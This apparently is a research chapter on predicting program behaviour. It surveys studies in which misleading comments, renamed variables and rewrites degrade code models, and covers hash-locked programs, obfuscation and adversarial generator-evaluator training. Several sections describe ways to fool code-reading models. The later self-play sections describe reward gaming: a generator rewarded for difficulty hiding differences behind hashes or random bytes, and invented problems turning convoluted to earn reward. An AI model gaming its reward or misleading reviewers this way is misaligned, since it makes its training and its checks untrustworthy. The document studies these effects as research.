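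Language models that predict a program's output are also sensitive to its wording, especially if they answer without reasoning first. Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeCrash*, tested 17 models on 1,279 output-prediction questions, 800 from CRUXEval and 479 based on people's solutions to programming problems. They altered the programs in ways that don't affect the answers:

| Change to the program | Average loss of accuracy, in percentage points |
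|---|---|
| More complicated versions of the same conditions | 1.6 |
| Meaningless names | 4.6 |
| Extra code that has no effect | 6.5 |
| All three changes above | 14.0 |
| Comments that wrongly describe the code | 13.5 |
| Comments that hint at a wrong answer | 11.1 |

Meaningless names lowered scores by 8.2 points on the programs people wrote, but by only 2.4 points on CRUXEval, where every function is already called `f`. The models had evidently been using the informative names in the human-written programs.

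Three models trained to reason lost less than two points when Lam and colleagues made all three changes to the code at once. False hints lowered the score of one of them, OpenAI's o3-mini, by 28 points on human-written programs when it reasoned at length and by 20 when it reasoned briefly. DeepSeek-R1 lost less than one point on the same programs. In one case, QwQ-32B worked out the right output, began to doubt it because of the hint, and wrote "Hmm" more than 12,000 times.

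Telling a model to ignore comments helped only a little when the model answered directly. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on human-written programs rose from 39.7% to 41.8%, compared with 67.8% without the false comments. Deleting the comments before the model reads the program is more reliable, since comments don't affect what the program does.

*TREAT* (2025) also found that reasoning helps. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were much less sensitive to such changes than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, whose performance fell by more than 20% on average.

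Results for some newer models are harder to interpret. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) altered CRUXEval's functions by either giving the variables common names taken from unrelated projects or restructuring the code, for example by replacing one kind of loop with another.

| Model | Original functions | New names | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
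| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 98.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 93.9% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 75.8% | 76.4% |

GPT-5.2 may have memorised answers to the benchmark, since it apparently scores 99% only when it gets the published function, input and prompt together. Its accuracy fell to 79.6% when the researchers changed only the inputs, and to 76.2% when they only added instructions about data types and errors to the prompt, though some of that second drop came from wrongly predicting errors. If GPT-5.2 did memorise answers, its original score was too high, and its drop on the rewritten functions overstates how much the new text misled it. Gemini 3 Pro's smaller losses are probably better evidence of how rewriting affects a strong model.

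In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested how well an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol could find security flaws in programs. Rewriting the programs without changing their test results reduced the agent's success rate from 63.3% to 36.8%.

A tool can undo some changes by putting every program into a standard form before the predictor reads it. For example, renaming the variables v1, v2, v3 and so on in order of appearance makes programs that differ only in variable names identical. But no tool can undo every change that preserves behaviour. If a tool gave two programs the same standard form exactly when they were equivalent, comparing the forms would decide equivalence, which is impossible by Rice's theorem. Whether a block of code ever runs is also undecidable in general, so a tool that removes unused code will always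 miss some.

### One line that changes the rest

Here is a short Python program:

```
min, max = max, min

def largest(numbers):
    return max(numbers)
```

The first line swaps the built-in functions `max` and `min`, so `max` finds the smallest number and `min` finds the largest. `largest([3, 8, 5])` therefore returns 3. Without the first line, it would return 8, as the rest of the text suggests.

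Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, built a test from swaps like this. They collected 1,000 Python functions from GitHub, each of which has a description and uses at least two built-in functions, and before each one they added a line that swaps two of the built-ins. The original code is then wrong, and the correct version exchanges the two names throughout. A model has to choose between the two versions, so guessing would score 50%.

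The researchers first tested models that only continue text, by comparing the probabilities they gave to the two versions. Every model gave the wrong version a higher probability every time. In the GPT-3 and OPT families, larger models favoured the wrong version more strongly, an example of *inverse scaling*, in which performance gets worse as models get larger. But size made little difference in the CodeGen family, and the larger of two Codex models did better. Chat models had to choose between the two versions directly. Anthropic's were right 10–18% of the time, and OpenAI's, including GPT-4, less than 4%.

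These scores are far lower than guessing would produce. Always choosing the opposite of GPT-4's answer would have been right nearly every time. The models had learned what the built-in names usually mean and relied on those meanings even when the program's first line changed them.

Some small models still failed the test years later. GPT-4o mini scored 1.65% and GPT-4.1 nano scored 2.80% in Miceli Barone and colleagues' work on program inequivalence. Asking the models to reason step by step raised these scores only to 1.90% and 14.35%. But DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason, scored 94.0% on a tenth of the test. The inverse scaling of 2023 was therefore not a lasting limit on language models.

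Reasoning does not always solve the problem. Marinov and colleagues tested open models, including some built for reasoning, and found that they tended to give symbols their usual meanings even when the rules redefined them.

### A value that nobody can find

Careful reasoning about the text is not enough to predict everything about this program:

```
read a text x
if hash(x) equals (a particular 256-bit number):
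    print "bananas"
otherwise:
    print "hello"
```

A *hash function* turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length. Computing a text's hash is quick, but for a good hash function, nobody knows a much better way to find a text with a given hash than trying texts one by one. The programmer chooses a secret text, computes its hash and writes that number into the program. The program prints "bananas" for the secret text and almost certainly "hello" for any other text that anyone will ever try.

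An example from Miceli Barone and colleagues uses SHA-3-256, a standard hash function with 256-bit results. Finding a matching text by trial and error would take about 10^77 attempts, or more than 10^51 years at 10^18 attempts a second. That estimate assumes the secret is hard to guess, but the secret in their example is "correct horse battery staple", a phrase from a popular web comic, so a search through well-known phrases would find it quickly.

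Much about the program is still easy to predict. Anyone can see that it contains an instruction to print "bananas", and can run it to find out what it prints for a given text. But it is hard to find a text that makes it print "bananas". Testing won't help, because a million random texts will all produce "hello".

Suppose a program outputs "bananas" only when its input text has a hash that is written into the program. If a predictor could efficiently find such a text for every program of this kind, we could use it to reverse the hash function efficiently. Given any hash, we could write it into the program and use the predictor to find a text that produces "bananas", and that text would have the given hash. So if no efficient method can reverse the hash function, no efficient predictor can find such a text for every program of this kind.

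Whether the program *ever* prints "bananas" is an easier question. There are so many possible texts that almost every 256-bit number is probably the hash of one of them, so "yes" is a safe answer. But this question also becomes hard if the program accepts only 128-bit inputs and replaces the hash function with a *pseudo-random generator*, G, which turns a 128-bit secret into 256 bits that look random. There are 2^128 possible inputs and 2^256 possible targets, so if the author picks the target at random, the chance that some input produces it is at most 1 in 2^128. But if the author gets the target by running G on a secret, that secret makes the program print "bananas".

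The two versions of the program differ only in the target number. To tell them apart, a predictor would have to distinguish the output of G from random bits. If G is secure, then by definition no efficient method can do this noticeably better than guessing.

All of this depends on the unproved conjecture that one-way functions exist. A function is *one-way* if it is easy to compute but any efficient method for reversing it has only a negligible chance of success on a random input. If such functions exist, secure pseudo-random generators exist too.

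The conjecture implies that P differs from NP, because if P equalled NP, an efficient program could reverse any function that is easy to compute. But proving that P differs from NP might not be enough to prove the conjecture. It would show that some problems are hard in the worst case, but the author needs problems that are hard in nearly every case and must also know their answers.

Even a proof of the one-way function conjecture would not show that SHA3-256 is secure. The conjecture is about how the difficulty of reversing a function grows as its inputs become arbitrarily long. People trust a particular hash function with 256-bit outputs mainly because experts have failed to break it.

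A diagonal program defeats one particular predictor and requires no unproved assumption. If G is secure, the programs built from it defeat every efficient predictor, though a predictor with unlimited time could still try all 2^128 inputs.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name any algorithms and are not publishing their methods, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which functions have become easier to reverse.

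There is indirect evidence that SHA-3-256 is not one of them. The companies said that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which are designed to resist quantum computers. One of these standards, the digital signature method SLH-DSA, relies on hash functions for its security, and some versions use a function closely related to SHA-3-256. A practical way to reverse SHA-3-256 would probably have raised doubts about SLH-DSA too.

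The announcement does not refute the one-way function conjecture either. That would require showing that efficient methods can reverse every easily computed function, not just a few widely used ones. But if a program's behaviour is hard to predict only because nobody knows how to reverse a certain function, it may become easy to predict once someone finds a weakness in that function.

### What a program's text can hide

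Although the secret text is hard to find, the instruction to print "bananas" is easy to see. *Obfuscation* means rewriting a program to make its text harder to understand without changing its behaviour. Cryptographers have studied how much an obfuscated program can hide in principle. They define an obfuscator as a program O that reads a program P and writes a program O(P) that behaves the same as P and is not too much longer or slower.

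The ideal is *virtual black-box obfuscation*. Anything that someone can efficiently work out from the text of O(P), they could work out almost as reliably only by running P on inputs of their choice. Reading the program would then give a predictor no advantage over testing it.

Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. The main idea is that someone who has a program's text can give it to another program as input:

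1. Choose two long random secrets, a and b. Let C be a program that outputs b if its input is a, and 0 otherwise. Let Z be a program that always outputs 0.
2. Let D be a program that reads the text of any program and runs it on a for a limited number of steps. D outputs 1 if the result is b, and 0 otherwise.
3. Someone who can run C or Z, but cannot see its text, has no feasible way to tell which one it is, because they would have to guess a. Being able to run D doesn't help, since any program they write without knowing a and b will almost certainly make D output 0.
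4. Someone who has the text of O(C) can give it to D, which outputs 1, because O(C) still behaves like C. If they give it O(Z) instead, D outputs 0.
5. Combine C and D into one program, with a switch in the input to choose between them, and combine Z and D in the same way. However an obfuscator rewrites these two programs, anyone with the text can tell them apart, but someone who can only run them cannot.

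The theorem does not rule out hiding information in some programs. For example, a program that checks a password can store the password's hash instead of the password, so a reader cannot learn a random password without reversing the hash function.

Barak and colleagues also defined a weaker goal, *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which requires that no efficient method can tell O(P) from O(Q) noticeably better than guessing when P and Q have the same behaviour and length. The obfuscator makes random choices, so each program has many possible obfuscated versions. The definition does not apply to pairs of programs that behave differently.

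This weaker guarantee still hides as much as any rewriting could. Suppose that Q is a version of P whose text hides some fact from every efficient method. If necessary, we can add unused code to P to make the two equally long. If an efficient method could learn the fact from O(P), it would also work on O(Q), since otherwise it could be used to tell O(P) from O(Q), which the guarantee rules out. Anyone with Q could then run the obfuscator to get O(Q) and learn the fact, which contradicts the assumption that Q hides it. So O(P) must hide it too.

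Indistinguishability obfuscation can also hide the instruction to print "bananas". Let H be a program that always prints "hello", padded with unused code to the length of the version of the "bananas" program that uses G. If the target in that program is random, almost certainly no input to G produces it, so the program behaves exactly like H. After obfuscation, no efficient method can tell the two apart. If an efficient method could detect that the random target in the obfuscated program had been replaced with the output of G on a secret, it could also distinguish the output of G from random bits.

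If both the obfuscator and G are secure, no efficient predictor can distinguish an obfuscated program that always prints "hello" from one that prints "bananas" for a single secret input. A reviewer can still reject any program that is too obscure to understand, although this means rejecting some harmless ones. A predictor that must classify every program correctly doesn't have that option.

Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) showed in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* how to build such an obfuscator for all circuits of polynomial size. These circuits can represent any program with a fixed input length and a polynomial limit on its running time. The method is far too slow for practical use, and its security depends on four unproved assumptions, each that a certain problem is hard even for algorithms that take somewhat more than polynomial time.

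One of these problems is *learning with errors*, which means finding a secret from many linear equations that each contain a small error. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for versions of this problem with extra algebraic structure (Root.cz, *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*). Researchers told NPR that the attack was completely impractical because it would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). The obfuscator relies on the version without this structure. Anthropic said in a post that three other papers it released that day had increased its confidence in the security of unstructured problems of this kind (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption*, 2026).

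Another of the four assumptions concerns mathematical groups that cryptographers usually build from elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could break this assumption. It is not publicly known whether the weaknesses announced on 5 December also affect it.

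## Training a program generator against a predictor

Writing misleading programs by hand is slow, but a language model can write thousands of them, and a predictor can then train on the results. Miceli Barone and colleagues built a contest around this idea, the *semantic inequivalence game*. One model, the generator, alters a program so that it behaves differently on at least one input. A second model, the evaluator, reads both versions and has to predict an input on which they differ. Each round has three steps:

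1. The generator receives a program P and writes an altered program Q, together with a *distinguishing input*, an input on which P and Q behave differently.
2. A computer runs both programs on that input. If they behave the same, the generator loses.
3. The evaluator receives P and Q, but not the generator's input, and proposes an input of its own. It wins if the programs differ on that input. Otherwise the generator wins.

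No person has to label anything, because running the two programs settles who won.

The original programs come from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. One program returns the length of the stretch of a list with the largest sum. The generator deleted a line that resets the running total to zero whenever it becomes negative. The two versions return the same result for every list without negative numbers. For the list −5, 1, 2, the original returns 2 and the altered version returns 1.

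The game treats a program that exceeds a time limit as one that never halts. The limit varies randomly between 2.5 and 5.5 seconds, because if it were fixed, the generator could write a program that waits just long enough and then gives P's answer. The system also removes comments so that the generator cannot mislead the evaluator with false ones.

### The training loop

In the main experiment, both models start as copies of GPT-4o mini. To measure how difficult an altered program is, the researchers give it to the evaluator ten times and calculate

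d = 10 × (1 − number of correct answers / 10).

If the evaluator succeeds four times out of ten, the difficulty is 6. Training then goes as follows:

1. Ask the generator to alter each original program, with a requested difficulty of 10.
2. Discard invalid results and measure the difficulty of the rest.
3. Turn each result into a training example, replacing the requested difficulty with the measured one. A program that the evaluator always solves becomes an example of a good response to a request for difficulty 0.
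4. Keep all the examples with a difficulty of at least 5, and add a fifth as many easier ones.
5. Train a fresh copy of GPT-4o mini on all the examples collected so far. This is the new generator. Repeat from step 1 until the average difficulty stops rising.
6. Train the evaluator on its own correct answers, then measure every difficulty again, since the old values no longer apply.

Most early alterations are easy, and without step 4 they would greatly outnumber the hard ones. The generator is also trained to predict how difficult its own programs are. The evaluator learns nothing from a program it never solves.

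The budget allowed seven rounds of generator training and one of evaluator training, which ended before the generator had reached its best.

### Gains inside and outside the game

The researchers tested the evaluator on alterations by the final generator:

| Programs altered from | Evaluator before training | Evaluator after training |
|---|---|---|
| Training exercises | 75.99% | 86.98% |
| Held-out exercises | 88.37% | 91.67% |

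The evaluator's failures fell by almost half on the training exercises and by more than a quarter on the held-out ones. Even before training, the evaluator did 12 points better on the held-out exercises, probably because the generator had learned tricks that worked best on the programs it was trained on. The held-out score is the better guide to performance on new programs, but the generator is less effective on those exercises.

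The gains outside the game are small and uneven. On the test that swaps the names of Python's built-in functions, training raised GPT-4o mini's score from 1.65% to 5.35% when it answered directly and from 1.90% to 2.30% when it reasoned first. GPT-4.1 nano, trained in nearly the same way, fell from 2.80% to 2.50% when it answered directly and from 14.35% to 10.05% when it reasoned first.

The version submitted for review reported higher scores for GPT-4.1 nano, 7.40% and 15.30%, but a bug in the checking program had spoiled some of that evaluator's training examples. The program treated outputs as equal only if they were the same object in memory, so two programs that each returned the list [1, 2] could count as different. It also accepted inputs that were invalid for the original program. Miceli Barone and colleagues fixed the bug, trained a new evaluator and corrected the scores. They do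 not treat the old evaluator's higher scores as a sign of real skill, since it did worse than the untrained model at recognising security fixes.

They also tested whether the corrected evaluators could recognise security fixes in Python and security flaws in C and C++. When the models answered directly or took a majority vote, both improved on both tests, but always by less than one percentage point. The consistency of the gains suggests a real but very small effect. When the models reasoned first, all four scores fell, by between 0.5 and 2.4 points. Some scores for writing code rose and others fell.

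The experiments do not show how much the contest itself contributed, because they included no comparison with programs altered by a generator not trained to fool the predictor. Earlier work suggests that programs from such a generator can help a lot. In *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022) had models write programming puzzles and solutions, and used a Python interpreter to discard wrong solutions. They did not aim for hard puzzles, which might have been too unlike the human-written ones in the test. With 100 attempts per puzzle, GPT-Neo 2.7B solved 7.5% of the test puzzles before training and 20.6% after training on a million of its own checked solutions. After training on solutions from a stronger model, Codex, it solved 38.2% if the interpreter had checked them and 21.5% if it hadn't, so a faulty checker can remove much of the benefit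 of generated data.

Another gap in the inequivalence game is that the two programs always differ, so the evaluator never trains on equivalent pairs. *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* (Poon and Miceli Barone, 2026) added equivalent pairs of Haskell programs, accepting each pair only with a machine-checked proof. One round of training raised the evaluator's accuracy from 87.57% to 91.34% on programs based on the training set, but only from 88.24% to 88.79% on programs based on unseen ones.

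Poon and Miceli Barone's evaluator gained up to 13.3 points on one category of an outside equivalence test, but stayed close to chance at finding flaws in C code. They attribute most of the improvement in reasoning to the training pairs of equivalent programs. Training on a mix of 937 equivalent and inequivalent pairs did give better results on equivalence tests than training on 1,839 inequivalent pairs. However, the runs that compared equal amounts of data used only about 150 pairs each, so the explanation is still tentative.

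### Why no evaluator is perfect

Miceli Barone and colleagues prove that no program can find a distinguishing input for every pair of inequivalent programs. A perfect evaluator is therefore impossible, even when it is given only programs that differ and does not have to decide whether they do.

Some pairs are easy in principle. If both programs halt on some input and give different outputs, a search that runs them on more and more inputs, for more and more steps, will eventually find it. The difficult pairs are those in which one program runs forever on every distinguishing input. For any program A and input n, the proof constructs a pair of this kind, F and G, whose inputs are whole numbers from 0 upwards:

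```
define F(x):
    if x is 0:
        run A on n
        return 1
    otherwise:
        loop forever

define G(x):
    if x is 0:
        return 1
    otherwise:
        return F(x - 1)
```

The published listing omits the last "return", which G needs in order to pass on F's result. The behaviour of the two programs depends on A:

| Input | F, if A halts on n | G, if A halts on n | F, if A never halts on n | G, if A never halts on n |
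|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | runs forever | 1 |
| 1 | runs forever | 1 | runs forever | runs forever |
| 2 or more | runs forever | runs forever | runs forever | runs forever |

F and G therefore differ on exactly one input, which is 1 if A halts on n and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect evaluator would have to identify that input, and so would determine whether A halts on n. Since this works for every A and n, a perfect evaluator would solve the halting problem.

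The proof depends on programs that run forever. If both programs halt on every input, trying the inputs one by one eventually reveals any difference between them. The same search works in the game if the time limit is fixed, because reaching the limit then counts as a result. So the theorem does not rule out a perfect evaluator for the game as people play it. Such an evaluator would need an enormous amount of time, and one with less time can still lose to programs that run slightly longer than it does.

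The proof also chooses both programs, whereas in the game the generator can only choose Q. Miceli Barone and colleagues deal with this by letting Q call the evaluator. Suppose P returns y₀ for the input x₀ and a different value, y₁, for the input x₁. The altered program is:

```
define Q(x):
    if x is x₀ or x₁:
        run the evaluator on F and G
        if it answers 1, return y₀
        otherwise, return y₁
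    otherwise:
        return P(x)
```

Suppose the evaluator is perfect. If A halts on n, the evaluator answers 1, so Q returns y₀ for both inputs and differs from P only on x₁. If A never halts on n, Q returns y₁ for both and differs from P only on x₀. The paper swaps these two cases, but its argument still holds once they are corrected. In both cases, finding the input on which P and Q differ amounts to finding out whether A halts on n. Q is a legal move even if the evaluator is imperfect, because Q returns the same output for x₀ and x₁ and P does not.

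This Q, however, runs the evaluator on F and G, not on P and Q. If the evaluator always returns an answer, a programmer could improve it by making it run Q on x₀ and x₁ to see which output has changed. A Q closer to the diagonal program avoids this weakness by running the evaluator on P and Q's own text. On the input that the evaluator returns, Q does whatever P does. On any other input, Q runs P and adds one character to its output. The two programs therefore agree on the input that the evaluator returned, but differ on every other input for which P halts. Every evaluator that always returns an answer fails in this way for every P that halts on at least two inputs.

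### Hard puzzles that teach nothing

In practice, the generator can defeat the evaluator without calling it, by locking the difference between P and Q behind a hash, as in the "bananas" program. Q then gets the maximum difficulty of 10. A generator rewarded only for difficulty should produce more and more of these programs once it discovers them. The evaluator would then stop learning, because it learns only from programs it solves.

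The experiments never reached that point, because the models could not run code to compute hashes and the generator was not strong enough to seriously challenge the evaluator. If the evaluator starts to fall behind, Miceli Barone and colleagues recommend a lower target difficulty, such as 7, at which the evaluator succeeds 30% of the time. As the evaluator improves, the same programs become easier for it, so the generator has to find harder ones to stay on target. The researchers have not tested this remedy, since they requested a difficulty of 10 throughout.

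A target success rate excludes impossible puzzles but can still reward useless ones. Suppose Q differs from P whenever the last decimal digit of the input's hash is 1, 2 or 3. An evaluator that cannot compute hashes and picks inputs at random will succeed about 30% of the time. The puzzle therefore meets a 30% target, but the evaluator learns nothing about reading programs from lucky guesses.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the reward to exclude impossible tasks. A single model invents short Python programs and practises on them by predicting outputs, finding inputs that produce a given output, and reconstructing programs from examples. Running the programs shows whether its answers are right. If the model solves a task in a share s of its attempts, it earns a reward of 1 − s for proposing the task, or nothing if s is 0 or 1. This formula gives the highest reward for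 the hardest tasks that the model still occasionally solves, although the paper describes it as favouring moderate difficulty.

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tried a reward that really does favour moderate difficulty, 1 − 2|s − 0.5|. The three schemes compare as follows:

| Share of attempts that succeed | Difficulty alone | *Absolute Zero* | Target of 50% |
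|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Aiming at 50% did not help. It lowered final accuracy by 2%.

*Absolute Zero* produced large gains with its own reward. A model with 7 billion parameters improved from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics, although it had practised only on programs it invented itself. Chae and colleagues found that the trained models did better than the original models when given only a few attempts at each problem, but that the original models did at least as well when given many. Training seems to have made the models more likely to find answers they could already find with enough attempts.

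Longer training makes the weakness of such rewards easier to see. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained models to prove theorems in the proof checker Lean, with one model inventing practice problems for another. Problems that were never solved earned no reward, nor did the easiest ones. Yet over nearly 200 rounds the invented problems became long and convoluted, and more than 80% of them required a proof that at least one of several statements was true. They were hard enough to earn a reward but helped little with the problems the researchers wanted to solve.

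Bailey and colleagues fixed this by adding a third model that scores each invented problem for clarity and for relevance to a problem still unsolved. The reward is this score multiplied by the difficulty reward. The problems then stayed simple, and the estimated long-run share of target problems solved was 7% higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers wrote the scoring instructions after reading many generated problems and noting their flaws, so the method still relies on human judgement about what makes a good problem.

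### Dropping difficulty as the reward

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) considered rewarding their program generator for difficulty but decided against it. The generator writes programs in a tiny language, and a second model, the learner, predicts the programs' output one byte at a time without ever seeing their text. Both models start with random weights.

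Difficulty was rejected as the generator's reward because a generator can make any output harder to predict by mixing in random bytes. No predictor can learn to predict those bytes, so it would keep failing and the generator would keep earning rewards. Mixing in random bytes is even easier than hiding a difference behind a hash, because the language has an instruction that reads a random byte.

Their replacement reward tries to measure whether an output builds on what the learner has learned. They calculate how training on the output would change the learner's weights, then compare that change with how the weights have moved since the halfway point of training so far. The reward is high if the change is large and points in nearly the same direction as that movement. An output the learner has already mastered would barely change the weights, and random bytes should push them in directions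 mostly unrelated to lasting progress.

A test with small models supports the new reward. The learner's average error on English web text was 5.34 bits per byte, compared with 7.75 when the programs were random and 5.96 when the researchers shuffled the rewards among the programs. Assigning every byte equal probability gives 8 bits. The researchers did not include difficulty as a reward in this comparison, so their case against it depends on the argument about random bytes.

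*CompassPlay* (2026) also rewards tasks according to how training on them would change the model, but it uses a fixed set of outside problems to decide which changes are useful. On Lean theorems, it used 40% less computing time than a method that rewards difficulty and solved as many problems, though each method was run only once. A difficulty score does not distinguish between tasks that have the same success rate but exercise different skills.

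Training still needs well-chosen tasks even when the checker is reliable. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) trained models to write Rust programs with formal proofs of correctness, so wrong solutions could not earn a reward, but the difficulty and variety of the proposed tasks still mattered.

### Who wins the race?

Training an evaluator against a generator makes the evaluator better at finding the kinds of differences that the generator produces. There is much weaker evidence that it improves the prediction of program behaviour more generally. As with any learned predictor, accuracy depends on where the programs come from, and here they come from one model altering short exercises.

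A wider range of opponents might help. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another in shared memory. A typical program evolved against a single opponent defeated only about 28% of human-written programs. Programs evolved against a growing list of earlier winners became more general. The evaluators for the Python and Haskell games each had only one round of training, and nobody has shown what many rounds would do.

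Miceli Barone and colleagues say that their game has no theoretical cap on performance, because no evaluator can be perfect. Their theorem guarantees that hard programs will always remain, but not that a generator will find them or that an evaluator can learn from them. A model with a fixed number of weights and a maximum reply length may stop improving while hard programs remain. However long training continues, the resulting evaluator is still a program, so infinitely many instances will remain hard for it.

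Training can also stall because one side gets too far ahead. The evaluator was ahead in the Haskell experiment, where seven rounds of generator training raised the average difficulty only from 0.50 to 1.18 out of 10. A more capable generator would have the advantage, because hiding a difference between two programs behind a hash check is far easier than finding it. Researchers can reward their own generator for keeping its programs solvable, but an attacker has no reason to do so.

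## Predictions that come with a checkable proof

A predictor can be trustworthy without winning this race if it backs each prediction with evidence that a simple program can check mechanically. Such evidence is called a *certificate*, or witness. If the checker rejects the certificate, the system outputs "I don't know". As long as the checker is correct, the system is a three-way predictor, and bad certificates don't lead to wrong answers, however many the model proposes.

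### A certificate that a loop ends

A *ranking function* proves that a loop ends, just as a measure in the tests by Medley and Manolios proves that a function stops calling itself. It assigns a whole number to each combination of values the program's variables can take. This number is at least zero whenever the loop starts another pass, and it gets smaller with every pass. For the countdown loop, n is a ranking function.

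This loop needs more thought:

```
read whole numbers x and y
while x > 0:
    replace x by x - y
    add 1 to y
```

Starting from x = 2 and y = −2, x becomes 4, 5, 5, 4, 2 and finally −1. Because x can rise, it is not a ranking function. No formula of the form ax + by + c works either. Each pass lowers such a formula by ay − b. If a isn't zero, this amount is negative for some y, so the formula sometimes rises. If a is zero, b must be negative for the formula to fall, but the formula then drops below zero once y is large enough, even if x is still positive.

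Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, prove that the loop ends by using two functions in turn, −y and then x:

1. While y is zero or negative, −y is at least zero and each pass lowers it by 1. This phase must end.
2. Once y is positive, it stays positive, so each pass lowers x by at least 1.
3. The loop continues only while x is above zero, so the second phase must end too.

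A program can check this by considering only one pass from arbitrary values of x and y, however many passes the loop makes. It can also reject a nearly correct proof. For example, if the second function is x − 2 instead of x, the loop starts another pass at x = 1 and y = 1 even though both functions are already −1.

The proof treats x and y as whole numbers of any size. Integers in C have a maximum size, so someone must separately show that x and y never exceed it.

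### A certificate that a loop never ends

Changing the minus sign to a plus and fixing the starting values gives a loop that runs forever:

```
x = 1, y = 0
while x > 0:
    replace x by x + y
    add 1 to y
```

The condition "x is at least 1 and y is at least 0" is a certificate. It holds at the start, and whenever it holds, the loop continues. If it holds before a pass, it also holds afterwards, because x + y is still at least 1 and y + 1 is still at least 0.

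In general, a certificate of this kind describes a set of configurations that the program enters, can never leave and cannot halt in. A repeated configuration is the simplest case, since the configurations between the two occurrences form such a set. But this program never repeats a configuration, because y grows with every pass.

*Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes another certificate for Turing machines that never repeat a configuration. It consists of two moments at which the head reaches a new furthest cell on the same side of the tape. If the machine is in the same state both times, and the tape looks the same as far back as the head travels between them, the machine will repeat those steps forever, each time further along the tape.

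Requiring a certificate for every verdict can make a predictor answer much less often. On programs from a software verification competition, GPT-5 supplied valid witnesses for only about 41% of its correct "can run forever" verdicts, so a system that required certificates would have withheld the rest.

### Language models that guess certificates

Older termination provers look for ranking functions of a fixed form, such as ax + by + c, and solve for the coefficients. They fail if no function of that form works. A learned model can suggest other forms. According to Li and colleagues, earlier neural methods learned a candidate function from records of a program's runs, then checked it with an automatic logic solver. LOOPY, the system presented in *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification* (Kamath, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024), instead uses a language model to generate ranking functions and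 checks them with Frama-C, a verification tool for C.

LIFT, described in *LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification* (Gong, Huang and He, 2026), prompts the model for an upper limit on the number of passes through a loop. For the countdown loop, n and 2n are valid limits, but n − 1 is too low. A formal checker tests each suggested limit. If one fails, LIFT analyses the failure and gives the model feedback for its next attempt. Its developers report that LIFT proved termination for 152 of 171 public benchmark programs, more than any existing tool they tested.

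Li and colleagues' system, RAINFALL, asks for ranking functions and also feeds the checker's objections back to the model. They compared it with seven other tools on programs that all halt:

| Tool | Proved, first set (170 programs) | Proved, both sets (358 programs) |
|---|---|---|
| RAINFALL | 161 | 333 |
| LOOPY | 150 | 314 |
| PROTON | 148 | 311 |
| LIFT | 140 | not tested |
| ddlTerm | 140 | not tested |
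| AProVE | 123 | 282 |
| UAutomizer | 116 | 283 |
| FreqTerm | 80 | 155 |

LIFT scored lower here than in its developers' own test, possibly because Li and colleagues ran it with a model they chose, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and limited it to six queries per program and 60 seconds per check. Language models and older methods also complement each other, since RAINFALL and PROTON together proved 346 of the 358 programs.

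RAINFALL has to check more than the ranking function. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the model changes "x − y" to "x − 1" in the loop above, so its ranking function, x, is valid but for the wrong program. RAINFALL therefore first compares the returned program with the original, then checks that the model has stated every condition the proof needs, and finally tests whether those conditions hold. On the first set of programs, these checks reported 3, 16 and 5 errors respectively.

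With a weaker model, the system gives an answer less often, but its answers are just as reliable because each one is checked. With GPT-5.5, RAINFALL proved that 163 of the 170 programs terminate, and with Qwen-Plus it proved this for 138. The check also makes memorisation matter less than usual, since a memorised ranking function that passes is still a proof. The test programs are public, though, so a model may have seen ranking functions for them, and its success rate could be lower on new programs.

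The checker can also run out of time on a correct guess. RAINFALL failed on nine of the 170 programs, and for three of these the checker accepted the model's candidate when given ten minutes instead of one. No checker can judge every ranking function, however long it runs, because deciding whether a formula with multiplication always decreases can be as hard as Hilbert's tenth problem, which no algorithm can solve. A formal proof with every step written out avoids this difficulty, because the checker only has to compare each step with the rules of logic, but the model then has to find those steps as well.

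### Silent but never wrong

Suppose a predictor answers "halts" or "runs forever" only when a checker accepts a formal proof of that answer, and answers "I don't know" if it finds no proof within its time limit. The diagonal program for this predictor runs the predictor on the program's own text, loops forever if the answer is "halts", and halts otherwise.

If the predictor returned "halts", the program would loop, and if it returned "runs forever", the program would stop. In either case, the checker would have accepted a proof of something false. A sound checker never does, so the predictor must return "I don't know", and the diagonal program then stops.

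Anyone can run the program to confirm that it stops, and the record of that run is a certificate. The predictor could not have written out this record within its time limit, because the run includes everything the predictor did. A predictor with a longer limit can give the right answer for this program, but it fails on its own diagonal program.

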